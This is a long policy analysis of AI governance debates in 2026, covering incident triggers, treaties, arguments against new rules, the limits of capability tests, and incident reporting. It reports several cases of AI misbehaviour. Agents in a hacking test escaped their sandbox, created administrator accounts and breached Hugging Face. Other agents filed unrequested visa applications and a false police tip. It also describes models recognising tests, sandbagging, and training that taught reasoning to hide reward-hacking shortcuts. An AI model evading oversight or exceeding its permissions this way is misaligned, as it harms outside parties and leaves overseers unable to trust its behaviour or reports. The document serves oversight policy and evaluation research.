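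The third criterion is the most important difference from existing laws. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* (Gomez and Machado) justifies it by arguing that a developer may know that someone has stolen its weights but is unlikely to see what the thief does with them. A rule that waits for confirmed harm would often bring in other governments too late to prevent it. The criterion is modelled on the World Health Organization's rule that countries must report certain diseases, such as smallpox, however few cases there are.

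Gomez and colleagues tried their criteria on ten incidents. Five led to escalation, two led to an alert, and the team discarded three, including an alleged ricin plot in India in which AI's role was unconfirmed. They made these judgements themselves and say that other assessors might decide some cases differently, so the exercise shows how the criteria work but not how accurate they are.

The criteria work least well for harms that never stop. At its peak, Grok produced about 6,700 sexualised images an hour, and OpenAI has estimated that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Such harms always cross borders, so a simple trigger would either apply permanently or never. Gomez and colleagues propose a method used by banks, which track their usual losses from fraud and raise an alarm when losses exceed an agreed limit. AI companies would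 first have to define these harms in the same way and measure them continuously. The fourth criterion also needs shared data, because no single developer can see that a rival's agents have the same fault.

### Standards without force and treaties without signatures

Supporters of a treaty say that standards don't restrain anyone. All ten members of the institute network could test a model the same way and find it dangerous, and the network would still have no power to block its release. A government might also point to its work on standards as a reason to put off harder decisions. Supporters of standards can answer that a pause needs evidence that both Washington and Beijing accept. If they used different tests, each could reject the other's findings as a trick to slow it down.

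Standards can also be given some force without a global treaty. Scholefield and colleagues describe a 2023 proposal by Robert Trager and others for an international body that would certify countries that enforce common standards. To be certified, a country would also have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified countries. Losing access to a large market is a real penalty, but it would do little to stop a state that wanted a powerful model for its army.

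The main objection to treaties is that they may come too late or never. Researchers who prefer informal cooperation point to economic and political rivalry, the different approaches of the United States, China and the EU, and slow negotiation and ratification. The nuclear precedent is discouraging. Countries approved the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1956, and its mandate under the Non-Proliferation Treaty came 12 years later. Chatham House, a London think tank, recommends preparing tools for particular kinds of AI crisis in advance, so that governments can respond without first agreeing on a comprehensive treaty.

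Supporters of treaties propose two ways to save time. The United States and China could begin with an agreement between themselves, or many countries could sign a framework convention, which sets out general duties and leaves the details to later protocols, as the UN climate convention did. But a framework that is easy to sign may be too vague to stop a model, so its supporters want it to list the protocols and their deadlines from the start.

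The two approaches also depend on each other. The Future Society (2026), a nonprofit that held expert discussions on preventing serious AI incidents, argues that red lines can define which risks are unacceptable, while incident monitoring provides the evidence to refine and enforce them. Scholefield and colleagues want mandatory incident reports because they think people may not support a treaty until they have seen concrete harm. That prediction is reasonable, but it creates a problem for anyone who wants a halt. Scher and colleagues warn that advances in AI could make their agreement less effective while governments wait.

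## The case for holding back new rules

People who want governments to hold back accept that waiting does some harm, but they expect bad rules to do more. They include free-market think tanks, critics of state AI laws and, for much of its term, the Trump administration. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have developed the argument most fully.

Some proposals would add no new duties for developers, at least for now. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, prefers to apply existing laws within each industry by default. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in March, asked Congress to make sure that national security agencies could understand frontier models and plan for the risks. That recommendation gave the companies no work. The plan started with keeping states out of AI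 regulation, according to Kim (2026), in *The White House has a plan for AI regulation*.

Others accept disclosure and reporting rules as a first stage but oppose licences, other approval rules and treaties that might come later. Narayanan and Kapoor list transparency requirements, reports of adverse events and whistleblower protection among the measures that would help however AI develops. Dean Ball, the main staff writer of the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, opposed California's SB 1047 but supported SB 53.

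### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will change society a great deal but slowly, as electricity did, because organisations adapt more slowly than technology advances. A developer can release a new model overnight, but a hospital still has to buy a product built on it, retrain staff and satisfy its regulators. If so, most accidents would appear gradually, leaving time to respond.

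Kapoor and Narayanan concede in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026) that attackers don't have to wait for cautious organisations to adopt AI. Their answer to misuse is resilience, the capacity of a system to withstand harm and recover. They propose screening orders for synthetic DNA and helping schools, hospitals and power grids find their own security flaws. They oppose "nonproliferation", their term for limits on who can have powerful AI, including licences and bans on open-weight models.

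Some people who would hold back new rules favour defences outside the model because a request often doesn't show what the user intends. Someone planning to trick an employee into revealing a password might ask for the same persuasive email as a marketing department. A mail filter can catch the fraudulent message whichever tool wrote it.

The usual case for approval weighs the losses from delay against a lower chance of catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can do this calculation, because there is no set of similar past events and no precise model from which to estimate that chance. Forecasters' guesses often differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI acts against its developer's or user's intentions on a vast scale, especially speculative, since the true risk may be zero. They think a democratic state should not restrict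 people's freedom because of beliefs that others can reasonably reject.

Kapoor and Narayanan judge an intervention by whether it restricts people because of harm that has not happened yet, burdens people other than the wrongdoers, and bypasses normal lawmaking. The more of these things it does, the stronger its justification must be. The export-control order that made Anthropic withdraw two models in June did all three. A licensing law passed by Congress would do only the first two, and SB 53's reporting duty does hardly any of them.

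They are confident about misalignment because they expect companies to correct misbehaving systems early. A robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might steal them, but its owner would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with something important. The incidents of 2026 fit this prediction only in part. They caused little reported lasting damage, and companies did investigate. But the unrequested visa applications happened twice, months apart, and the false police tip went unnoticed for more than two months, and companies cannot correct such behaviour until they detect it.

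### Tests that outlive their usefulness

"Regulation invites path dependency," Ball told the 80,000 Hours podcast in December 2025. He expects rules based on training compute, such as SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, to "age really poorly". If he is right, governments will still be enforcing today's thresholds after they no longer reflect how dangerous a model is.

Ball's best example is how models might learn new skills after training. Developers might give a model a much larger working memory, which would not change much about how it is governed. Or the model might update its own weights as it worked, in which case the results of a test before release would apply only to an earlier version. Ball did not want legislators to assume either outcome.

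Narayanan and Kapoor see the same danger in legal categories. A law that treats all of insurance as "high-risk" puts software that reads scanned forms in the same class as software that decides claims. Lorica applies the point to proposals to pause recursive self-improvement. Lorica asks whether a ban would cover a coding agent that improves a training pipeline, or one that runs experiments and picks the best results.

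The historical evidence is mixed. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who released some. Encryption later became the basis of online banking. Officials had misjudged the technology, but courts and the executive branch eventually corrected the mistake by lifting the restrictions. Ball also points out, correctly, that no catastrophe occurred that SB 1047 would have prevented, but one year without a catastrophe is little evidence about the risk of a rare one.

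Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Ball, gave the best reply. He argued that institutions take time to set up, so a government that waits until a risk is clear may act too late. If it starts early, it can find out which rules work and improve them. Wiblin also doubted that the technology would ever stop changing.

Ball makes an exception for threats that people can define in advance. Governments began replacing their encryption before anyone had a quantum computer able to break it, because they knew what such a computer would do. He thinks biosecurity and cybersecurity threats are somewhat similar, though less well defined. So his argument is weaker against testing AI models for biological and hacking abilities than against a general system for governing AI. Legislators can also make rules easier to revise, as New York did by giving a regulator the power to change them.

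### Small firms and open models

Compliance costs fall hardest on small companies because much of the work is the same at any size. A $2 million audit would cost a company with $20 million in sales 10% of its revenue, but a company with $10 billion in sales only 0.02%. Critics of early rules therefore predict that such rules would lead to fewer competitors and fewer open models.

Narayanan and Kapoor see this as a safety problem as well as an economic one. If thousands of products depend on the same model, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can attack all of them, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Licensing could also mean that only researchers at a few companies have the access they need to study safety. Ball worries about political power, and thinks open-source AI might keep a handful of companies from dominating society, although he admits he could be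 wrong.

A legislature can avoid much of this by exempting smaller companies. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with revenue above $500 million, and training a model above its computing threshold is too expensive for most start-ups. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose something similar in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, arguing that frontier rules should cover large AI developers instead of particular models or uses. Regulating developers also makes the rules less dependent on a computing threshold that will go out of date.

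Markets can become concentrated without any AI law. Ali points out in *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology* that Amazon, Microsoft and Google already control about two-thirds of the cloud computing market. Ali accepts that AI is a normal technology and concludes that it needs normal regulation, such as the pricing rules that states and Congress imposed on railways when railways carried 90% of the country's coal. Competition law could require cloud companies to treat customers equally, or break them up if necessary.

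Neither answer fully addresses the concern about open models. If a licence stopped the largest developers from publishing weights, small firms would lose models they build on, even if the law exempted those firms. The argument about concentration is therefore a serious objection to licensing open-weight models but a weak objection to making the biggest companies report incidents.

### The race with China

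Some opponents of new rules fear that American restrictions would let Chinese developers take the lead. This was a common theme when the Trump administration published its Action Plan in July 2025. The White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump’s Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025) quotes the American Innovators Network, which represents smaller technology companies, praising "bold and decisive action to counter China’s growing influence".

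Kapoor and Narayanan lend some support to this fear, since they think rival states can match frontier abilities within months. A long approval process could use up a lead that short. But they conclude that if restrictions keep an ability from adversaries for only a few months, governments should use those months to strengthen their defences. They also warn that a model trained to refuse all work on software flaws would be useless to defenders, while a determined attacker could train another.

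Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with many of their allies about the AI race. They see no straightforward reason for countries to compete by lowering safety standards, because accidents mostly hurt the country that allows them. They compare AI with nuclear power, which never had an arms race like the one over nuclear weapons. But their comparison leaves out military AI and cyberattacks on other countries. Accidents can also cross borders. In the summer of 2026, badly designed experiments at AI companies led to attacks on government websites in Australia as well as the United States.

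They also argue that regulation need not slow a country down. A country gains from AI by using it widely, and people may adopt a technology faster when the law is clear. They cite a 2000 American law that made electronic signatures valid, and the 2016 rules for small drones, after which the number of registered drones rose rapidly. That rise is weak evidence of faster adoption, since people are more likely to register drones when the rules require it.

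Some rules help rivals more than others. A company can file an incident report without slowing its research, but a month's wait before every release delays its sales, and a general halt stops its research. The argument about China is therefore strongest against a halt that China has not joined, and it gives little reason to oppose disclosure.

### Relying on existing law

If existing law is enough, regulators, courts and ordinary security practice should be able to handle most AI harms as they arise. Narayanan and Kapoor note that most high-risk sectors already have strict rules, which apply whether or not a company uses AI. For example, a bank that breaks lending law can't excuse itself by blaming its software.

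In cybersecurity, Kapoor and Narayanan note, automated tools have found software flaws on a superhuman scale for years. Anyone could download many of these tools, yet they came to be used mainly for defense, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier changes were painful, with 15-year-olds taking down major websites, and that government action might have reduced the damage. Derek Thompson, the journalist whose essay they were answering, thinks AI is different because its new abilities can surprise even its developers.

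Liability has limits when the damage is enormous. Ball mocked relying on it alone: "the terrorist is liable for the pandemic, and I look forward to suing them." He thinks AI companies also have a responsibility to reduce well-known dangers.

The incidents of mid-2026 exposed a larger gap. The central point of *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) is that the harm arose during research and testing, before the public had access to the models. Rules for hospitals and banks cover what those organisations do with a product, but in these incidents there was no product or customer. A company whose systems an agent had broken into might be able to sue, but only if it found out. MacCarthy and Beier cite a report that AI companies were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which their experiments had gone wrong.

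Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that resilience also has a political problem. It requires Congress to provide money and many agencies to work together, and the federal government is not good at either. By May 2026 it had taken no concrete action even on transparency and auditing, which both sides supported. Kapoor and Narayanan warned that governments that didn't invest in resilience would be forced into harsher and less effective measures. The Commerce Department imposed its export controls on Anthropic the following month.

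The two sides disagree less about voluntary testing before release. Kapoor and Narayanan consider it a fairly mild intervention that could give defenders time to prepare for a new ability.

### Who changed position in 2026

The administration changed its position the most, but it began to do so before the summer's incidents. A Lawfare podcast in May discussed how Anthropic's Mythos model had already changed the administration's attitude to AI risk. The executive order on testing followed in early June, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed it, according to Newsday.

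The incidents did not immediately persuade the White House to propose binding rules. On 29 September, Trump signed an accord with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI. The companies promised to set up internal controls, have an outside auditor check them, and form board committees to review the results (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Basu (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord "morally binding", and the text allowed that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" later.

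Within weeks, an administration that had wanted to keep states from regulating AI was making its own demands about incident reports. It later made demands about audits, still without a statute.

Ball had changed position earlier, because of a new model rather than an accident. OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, convinced him that AI reasoning would improve quickly, which made him readier to support SB 53. He still did not support compulsory approval, and in May 2026 he was promoting a voluntary system in which government testers would "kick the tires" of new models. On 26 June, in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), he called the administration's testing programme involuntary licensing in practice and complained that "nobody knows what the requirements are". His employer is relevant to how much weight his later views deserve, since he announced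 in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI* that he would build a team to shape OpenAI's frontier AI policy.

On 2 November, Lorica still preferred existing sector law, but thought testing internal models before they help build their successors was more practical than banning self-improvement. Lorica questioned who would set the criteria.

Narayanan and Kapoor have kept their main position. Narayanan argued in a keynote published on 13 July, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), that the normal technology view remains correct "unless and until" something breaks the pattern, such as recursive self-improvement. Narayanan defended the view again on 9 October in The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026). A month later, Narayanan and Kapoor founded a research organisation with Rishi Bommasani, the first author of the California Report. Its launch essay,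 *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), still centres on resilience.

The new organisation will also look for evidence that could prove its founders wrong. It plans to test regularly whether AI agents can do open-ended AI research, where success is hard to check automatically. In the first round, expert reviewers firmly rejected the agents' papers. Those agents used models from July or earlier, and developers have released stronger ones since.

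## Can capability tests tell governments what they need to know?

Every capability test, like that trial of research agents, covers one version of a model, with one set of tools, on the tasks the testers thought of. How much this matters depends on what a government wants to do with the result. A disclosure law only requires companies to publish their tests. An approval rule needs a score strong enough to justify keeping a product off the market, and a treaty needs one that a rival government will accept.

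### Why a low score can be wrong

Most errors in testing make a model look less dangerous than it is, often because testers don't get the model to perform as well as it can. In a pilot report on sabotage, Anthropic (2025) measured how well a model could undermine its users' work, but warned that it was not highly confident that its tests had brought out these abilities.

Software faults in the international network's joint test of agents give an idea of how large this error can be. They affected up to 40% of the tasks an agent failed. Suppose an agent fails 50 tasks out of 100, and faults affect 20 of those failures. If it would otherwise have solved half of those 20, its score should have been 60 instead of 50.

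Participants can distort a study in the same direction. METR (2026) has run experiments on how much AI speeds up developers. The developers submit tasks, then do some of them without AI. In a February update, 30% to 50% of them said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. Those were probably the tasks where AI helps most, so METR concluded that its estimate of the speed-up was likely too low.

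A test also becomes less informative once models can solve nearly all of its tasks. If one model solves 97 tasks out of 100 and its successor solves 99, the two could be nearly equal in ability or far apart. Claude Opus 4.6 had reached this point on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work by February 2026, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. Harder tests take a long time to build, partly because testers need skilled people to attempt the same tasks for comparison. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported from METR's own testing that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

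Models can also sometimes recognise that they are being tested. Bengio and colleagues had found that this was becoming more common, and METR (2026) raised it in March when reviewing Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6. METR judged the risk of sabotage low, but good behaviour is weaker evidence if the model may have known that it was in a test. Suppose a model recognises 80% of tests and behaves perfectly in those, but misbehaves in 5% of other tests and 5% of real tasks. Testers will measure a misbehaviour rate of 1%. More tests of the same kind would make them more confident in that figure without bringing it closer to 5%.

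Finally, a model may gain tools after testing, or the developer may build a better agent around it. Anthropic tried to allow for this in February by asking staff whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Even the staff disagreed at first about what those months of engineering might add, and five of the 16 who took part did not initially choose the lowest answer, "unlikely".

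### What a survey of 16 people could show

Anthropic relied on this survey because it had few useful tests left. Anthropic's February risk report argued that Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. According to the report, Opus 4.6 could not do the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Anthropic also treated AI research as an early proxy for other fields, reasoning that a model that couldn't automate AI research was unlikely to automate dangerous work in biology either.

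METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The lowest answer available in the staff survey was a chance below 50%, so someone who put the chance at 40% and someone who put it at one in a million would have ticked the same box. Staff read at the start that the survey was one of Anthropic's main inputs for deciding whether the model had crossed a threshold, and a table heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR thought both could push people towards lower answers.

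Anthropic then followed up with the five people whose answers implied more risk. It reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had decided on reflection that the model was less capable. METR saw only summaries of these conversations and had no reason to think that Anthropic pressed anyone hard. But a company that questions only the worrying answers is likely to end up with fewer of them. METR's experiments with programmers had also made it sceptical that people can judge how much AI affects their own work.

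METR's most important objection was that Anthropic had asked about full automation, but AI could speed up research dramatically well before that. If models did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results, while people only chose the direction, progress could become much faster.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on evidence from outside the report: its own tests, and months of use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field. An examiner who has to decide before release can't have that evidence from use.

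METR describes only a limited response from Anthropic. Anthropic's original report said that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold, although one had never answered the question directly. METR expected Anthropic to correct this and dropped the complaint from an updated version of its review. It still objected to the survey's design and recommended a larger sample, neutral wording and an answer such as "<1% chance". It also wanted Anthropic to report harder numbers, such as the efficiency of its algorithms over time. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review but let METR publish it without redactions.

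### How fast Anthropic's research is speeding up

METR saw numbers of that kind when it assessed how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) points out that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models itself.

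METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Well-specified tasks have a clear goal, and testers can easily check whether a model has met it. Most of the published evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The estimate depends considerably on how analysts interpret that evidence.

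| Basis of the estimate | Speed of progress, compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Index scores of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Index scores under other analytical choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Index scores including all developers' models | 1.4 times |

METR gave two possible reasons why the figure was lower when it included other developers. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make the acceleration look larger than it is. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make the index a poor way to compare their models with Anthropic's. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up,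 but said this was substantially uncertain.

Outsiders would have found the acceleration hard to see. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace had barely changed, apart from one jump at Claude Mythos. Adding the latest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

In August, Anthropic's public report described a large speed-up from AI that fell short of a doubling. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said it was plausible that Anthropic had already passed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. The public statement may have been accurate, but it left out how close Anthropic was to a doubling, which a government deciding whether to prepare for one would have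 wanted to know.

Anthropic redacted most of METR's most informative evidence from the November report, including important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together. Other experts might have interpreted it differently if they had seen it. Halfway through the project, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety.

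The exact figure mattered to Anthropic because its policy sets a threshold that applies when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, if AI is a plausible cause. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed this threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

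Cotra also tried to work out what a doubling would mean for the researchers themselves. A model's capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If compute grows no faster than before and overall progress doubles, algorithms must be improving more than twice as fast, perhaps two to three times. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally,

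progress in algorithms ∝ √(labour × experiment compute).

Labour would then have to rise by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times. Because good ideas get harder to find, Cotra raised the estimate to about ten times, but stressed that it was very uncertain. Anthropic staff had informally reported a gain of about 12 times. The two figures are close, but METR had explained in the spring why such self-reports deserve little trust, and Cotra's result changes a lot if labour matters more or less than experiments.

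By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research, although AI was automating some parts of it. Google may be behind Anthropic in this respect, or it may have measured something else. Governments can't tell which until companies use a common measure and let somebody check the data.

### When reasoning stops revealing shortcuts

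Evaluators can get around the weaknesses of test scores by reading a model's written reasoning for signs of cheating or deception, as METR did in its Frontier Risk Report on four companies. This works only if the reasoning reflects what the model is doing.

Google measured how training can weaken that link. A model trained to earn high scores sometimes finds shortcuts that score well without doing the task as intended. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's results from one small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. The reasoning failed to mention 11.2% of the shortcuts at the start of training and 36.4% by the end. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%.

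Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and, in line with the 26% increase, 126 at the end. An evaluator reading the reasoning would have found 89 at first and 80 later, and might have thought the model was improving. But the number of shortcuts the reasoning didn't mention would have risen from 11 to 46. An evaluator who only searched for suspicious words would have been even more reassured.

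The result comes from one small run, but Google also did a similar run in which the penalty no longer reached the reasoning, and mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change.

Evaluators can still learn from a model's reasoning. Even at the end of the run, the model mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts. Reasoning that describes cheating is strong evidence that the model cheated, but reasoning that doesn't mention any is much weaker evidence that it didn't. Evaluators should compare the reasoning with the finished work and with logs of what the model did. They also need to know how the developer trained the model, because they can't tell from the reasoning alone whether a model that mentions no shortcuts behaved well or learned not to mention them. The evidence in METR's report on the four companies would be less reliable if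 any of them had trained its models under this kind of penalty.

A model may also have abilities that affect its reasoning but that nobody has thought to test. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro was unusually good at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark for that ability did not exist yet.

### Whether public bodies can do the testing

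A government that doesn't want to rely on companies or on METR needs its own evaluators. In the EU, the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when its enforcement powers began in August (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). METR's assessment of one question at Anthropic took about 27 person-weeks, which gives an idea of how much 36 people could cover.

Google's safety report covers four broad areas of risk: biological, chemical and other weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. If the AI Office examined all four at five companies as thoroughly as METR examined research acceleration, it would need about 550 person-weeks. Its 36 staff have about 470 person-weeks in a quarter, before subtracting holidays and other work. They could do this once every six months, but it would take more than half their time. In practice, they will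 have to rely on companies' own tests in most cases and investigate a few in depth.

The AI Office can compel companies to cooperate, an advantage over METR, which relies on their willingness. METR acknowledged that its readiness to criticise redactions could affect its future access, according to Bot Mutiny. A public body with legal powers has less reason to worry about losing access, although it may still have to keep trade secrets out of its published findings.

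Britain's AI Security Institute relies instead on promises of access, which most of the major developers were slow to keep. It has since gained enough access to test Claude Mythos 5, in an exercise that caused an incident. The institute has also helped run the international network's joint tests, so it has experience with practical problems such as unreliable graders and faulty software. This expertise is valuable to other countries, but the institute's access depends on the consent of companies, which are most likely to withhold it when they have something to hide.

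The American centre, CAISI, also depends on agreements with companies for its early access to models. The administration's testing framework is still secret, so outsiders can't tell how much CAISI sees or what it does with a worrying result. Congress could get some of the missing evidence by subpoenaing Anthropic, a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Mowshowitz supports.

Governments are probably best placed to test AI models for weapons capabilities. METR says it lacks expertise in areas such as biological weapons and cybersecurity, whereas governments employ specialists in both and can give them access to classified information. But judging whether AI is speeding up a company's research requires people who know how that research is done, and the companies want to hire the same people. One member of METR's team at Anthropic had discussed a job there and turned down an offer.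 METR disclosed this and had a colleague review the person's work. Government agencies will face the same problem, and they can usually offer only lower salaries.

### Which decisions tests can support

A high score can justify requiring safeguards. A model that breaks into a realistic practice network has that ability, provided the testers have made sure it did not learn the solution in training. Weak prompting, faulty software and a model deliberately underperforming can all lower scores, so they don't cast doubt on a high one. Tests can also show whether an update has made a model more capable, as long as the tasks are hard enough and the test settings stay the same.

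Regulators can conclude less from a low score than from a high one. A low score is fairly reassuring if the model is clearly weaker than one the public has used for months without the harm in question, but a new frontier model can't be compared this way. A regulator could still use a low score to allow release with particular tools and safeguards, and require a new test when either changes.

Current tests can't show that a model will almost never misbehave. If testers run 300 tasks and see no misbehaviour, they can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 1%, because the upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of tasks. If a company's agents carry out a million tasks a month, they could still misbehave in up to 10,000 of them. To show that the rate is below one in a million, testers would need to run about three million tasks and see no misbehaviour. Those tasks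 would also have to resemble real use, and the model would have to be unable to recognise them as tests.

The draft SAFE AI Act would let CAISI limit the speed of progress, but tests are also not precise enough to enforce such a limit. If the limit were 1.5 times the earlier rate, Anthropic would have broken it according to its own models' index scores, but not according to the estimate that includes other developers' models. CAISI would have to choose the measure before it set the limit, and the company would have a strong reason to argue for the other measure. The same estimates are good enough for decisions that don't depend on the exact number, such as asking for more data or reviewing a company more often.

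Legislators who want approval before release therefore have to decide what happens when the tests are inconclusive. If developers must prove that a frontier model is safe, few could with present methods. If the government must prove that it is dangerous, as Anthropic's draft bill would require, some dangerous models will reach the market because the examiners did not find a prompt that revealed the danger within 30 days.

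## Do reporting rules bring serious incidents to light?

When examiners miss a danger before release, the next chance to learn about it is usually an incident. A reporting rule helps only if somebody notices the incident, decides the rule covers it, and files a report that others can use. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. By the autumn, Anthropic, Meta and Google had disclosed similar cases. On 30 November, Fischer and Presta (2026) observed in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies were still deciding for themselves how, when and what to report.

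### Who knew about the Hugging Face breach, and when

The agents were taking a test of hacking ability, with some safeguards switched off, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. They broke into Hugging Face to find material to help them with the test. Most of them ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale. The agents carried out tens of thousands of actions over a weekend, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's later technical report.

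| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents in earlier training runs reach the internet without permission | A team inside OpenAI |
| 27 June | A security tool flags odd activity, which responders trace to a hacking test. They let the test continue | OpenAI's on-call staff |
| 5 July | Responders find that an intruder has taken over an internal software service, and take it offline | OpenAI's responders, though their leaders do not realise that agents have been passing messages to one another |
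| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests | |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack, which it has already reported to law enforcement | The public, but nobody knows whose agents they were |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack affected OpenAI's data | Neither company suspects OpenAI's agents |
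| 19 July | A new alert shows agents attacking OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI's security staff, who see no link to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face passwords among files its agents had stored, and contacts Hugging Face | Both companies |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role | The public |

About 55 days passed between the first sighting of unauthorised internet access and the discovery that OpenAI's agents had attacked another company. OpenAI told the public a day later. A shorter reporting deadline would have saved almost no time, because nearly all the delay came before OpenAI understood what had happened. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

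On 31 July a European Commission official told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed the Commission of their incidents "bilaterally before they become public", as Foo (2026) reported for Reuters. OpenAI discovered its role in the breach only on 20 July, so if the official was right, the Commission learned of it that day or the next, before OpenAI's blog post. OpenAI gave this briefing privately, and the official said more information was on its way. OpenAI also notified the AI Office under the AI Act, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. If the breach counted as a serious cybersecurity breach under the EU's Code of Practice, the five-day deadline for a first report would have been 25 July.

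In the United States, the first official notice came from the victim, Hugging Face. It reported the breach to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

### Whether OpenAI had to report it

California officials said the breach fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a GovAI policy brief by Zaheed Kara published in September. Arnold and Llerena (2026) had already checked the breach against the law in July, in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. Three of the law's four reporting triggers require injury, death or enormous damage. The agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private collections of code, but they hurt nobody. Only the fourth trigger, for a model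 that deceives its developer, could apply, and only if the breach met all of its conditions.

The first condition is deception. The agents got round OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen material, which might count as deception. But they might have used every means they could find without trying to hide anything. OpenAI later described agents creating their own administrator accounts, which undermines a developer's controls but doesn't require deceiving anyone.

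The second condition, that the behaviour happened outside a test designed to elicit it, is easier to meet. OpenAI wanted to measure hacking ability and, as far as Arnold and Llerena could tell, had not planned for an attack on a real company. The last condition is the hardest to meet, because the breach had to demonstrate a "materially increased catastrophic risk" and limited losses at one technology company fall far short of mass casualties.

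Arnold and Llerena object that this gets the order wrong. A company often can't tell whether an agent was deceptive, or how much danger it revealed, until somebody has investigated, and a report is meant to help start that investigation. They would base the duty to report on how much the government could learn from an event: whether it was unexpected, revealed an advanced ability in a field such as hacking or biology, or exposed a security failure. The Hugging Face breach would meet all three criteria. California's report is so short that a wider trigger would place little burden on companies, and legislators could keep the narrow triggers for longer reports.

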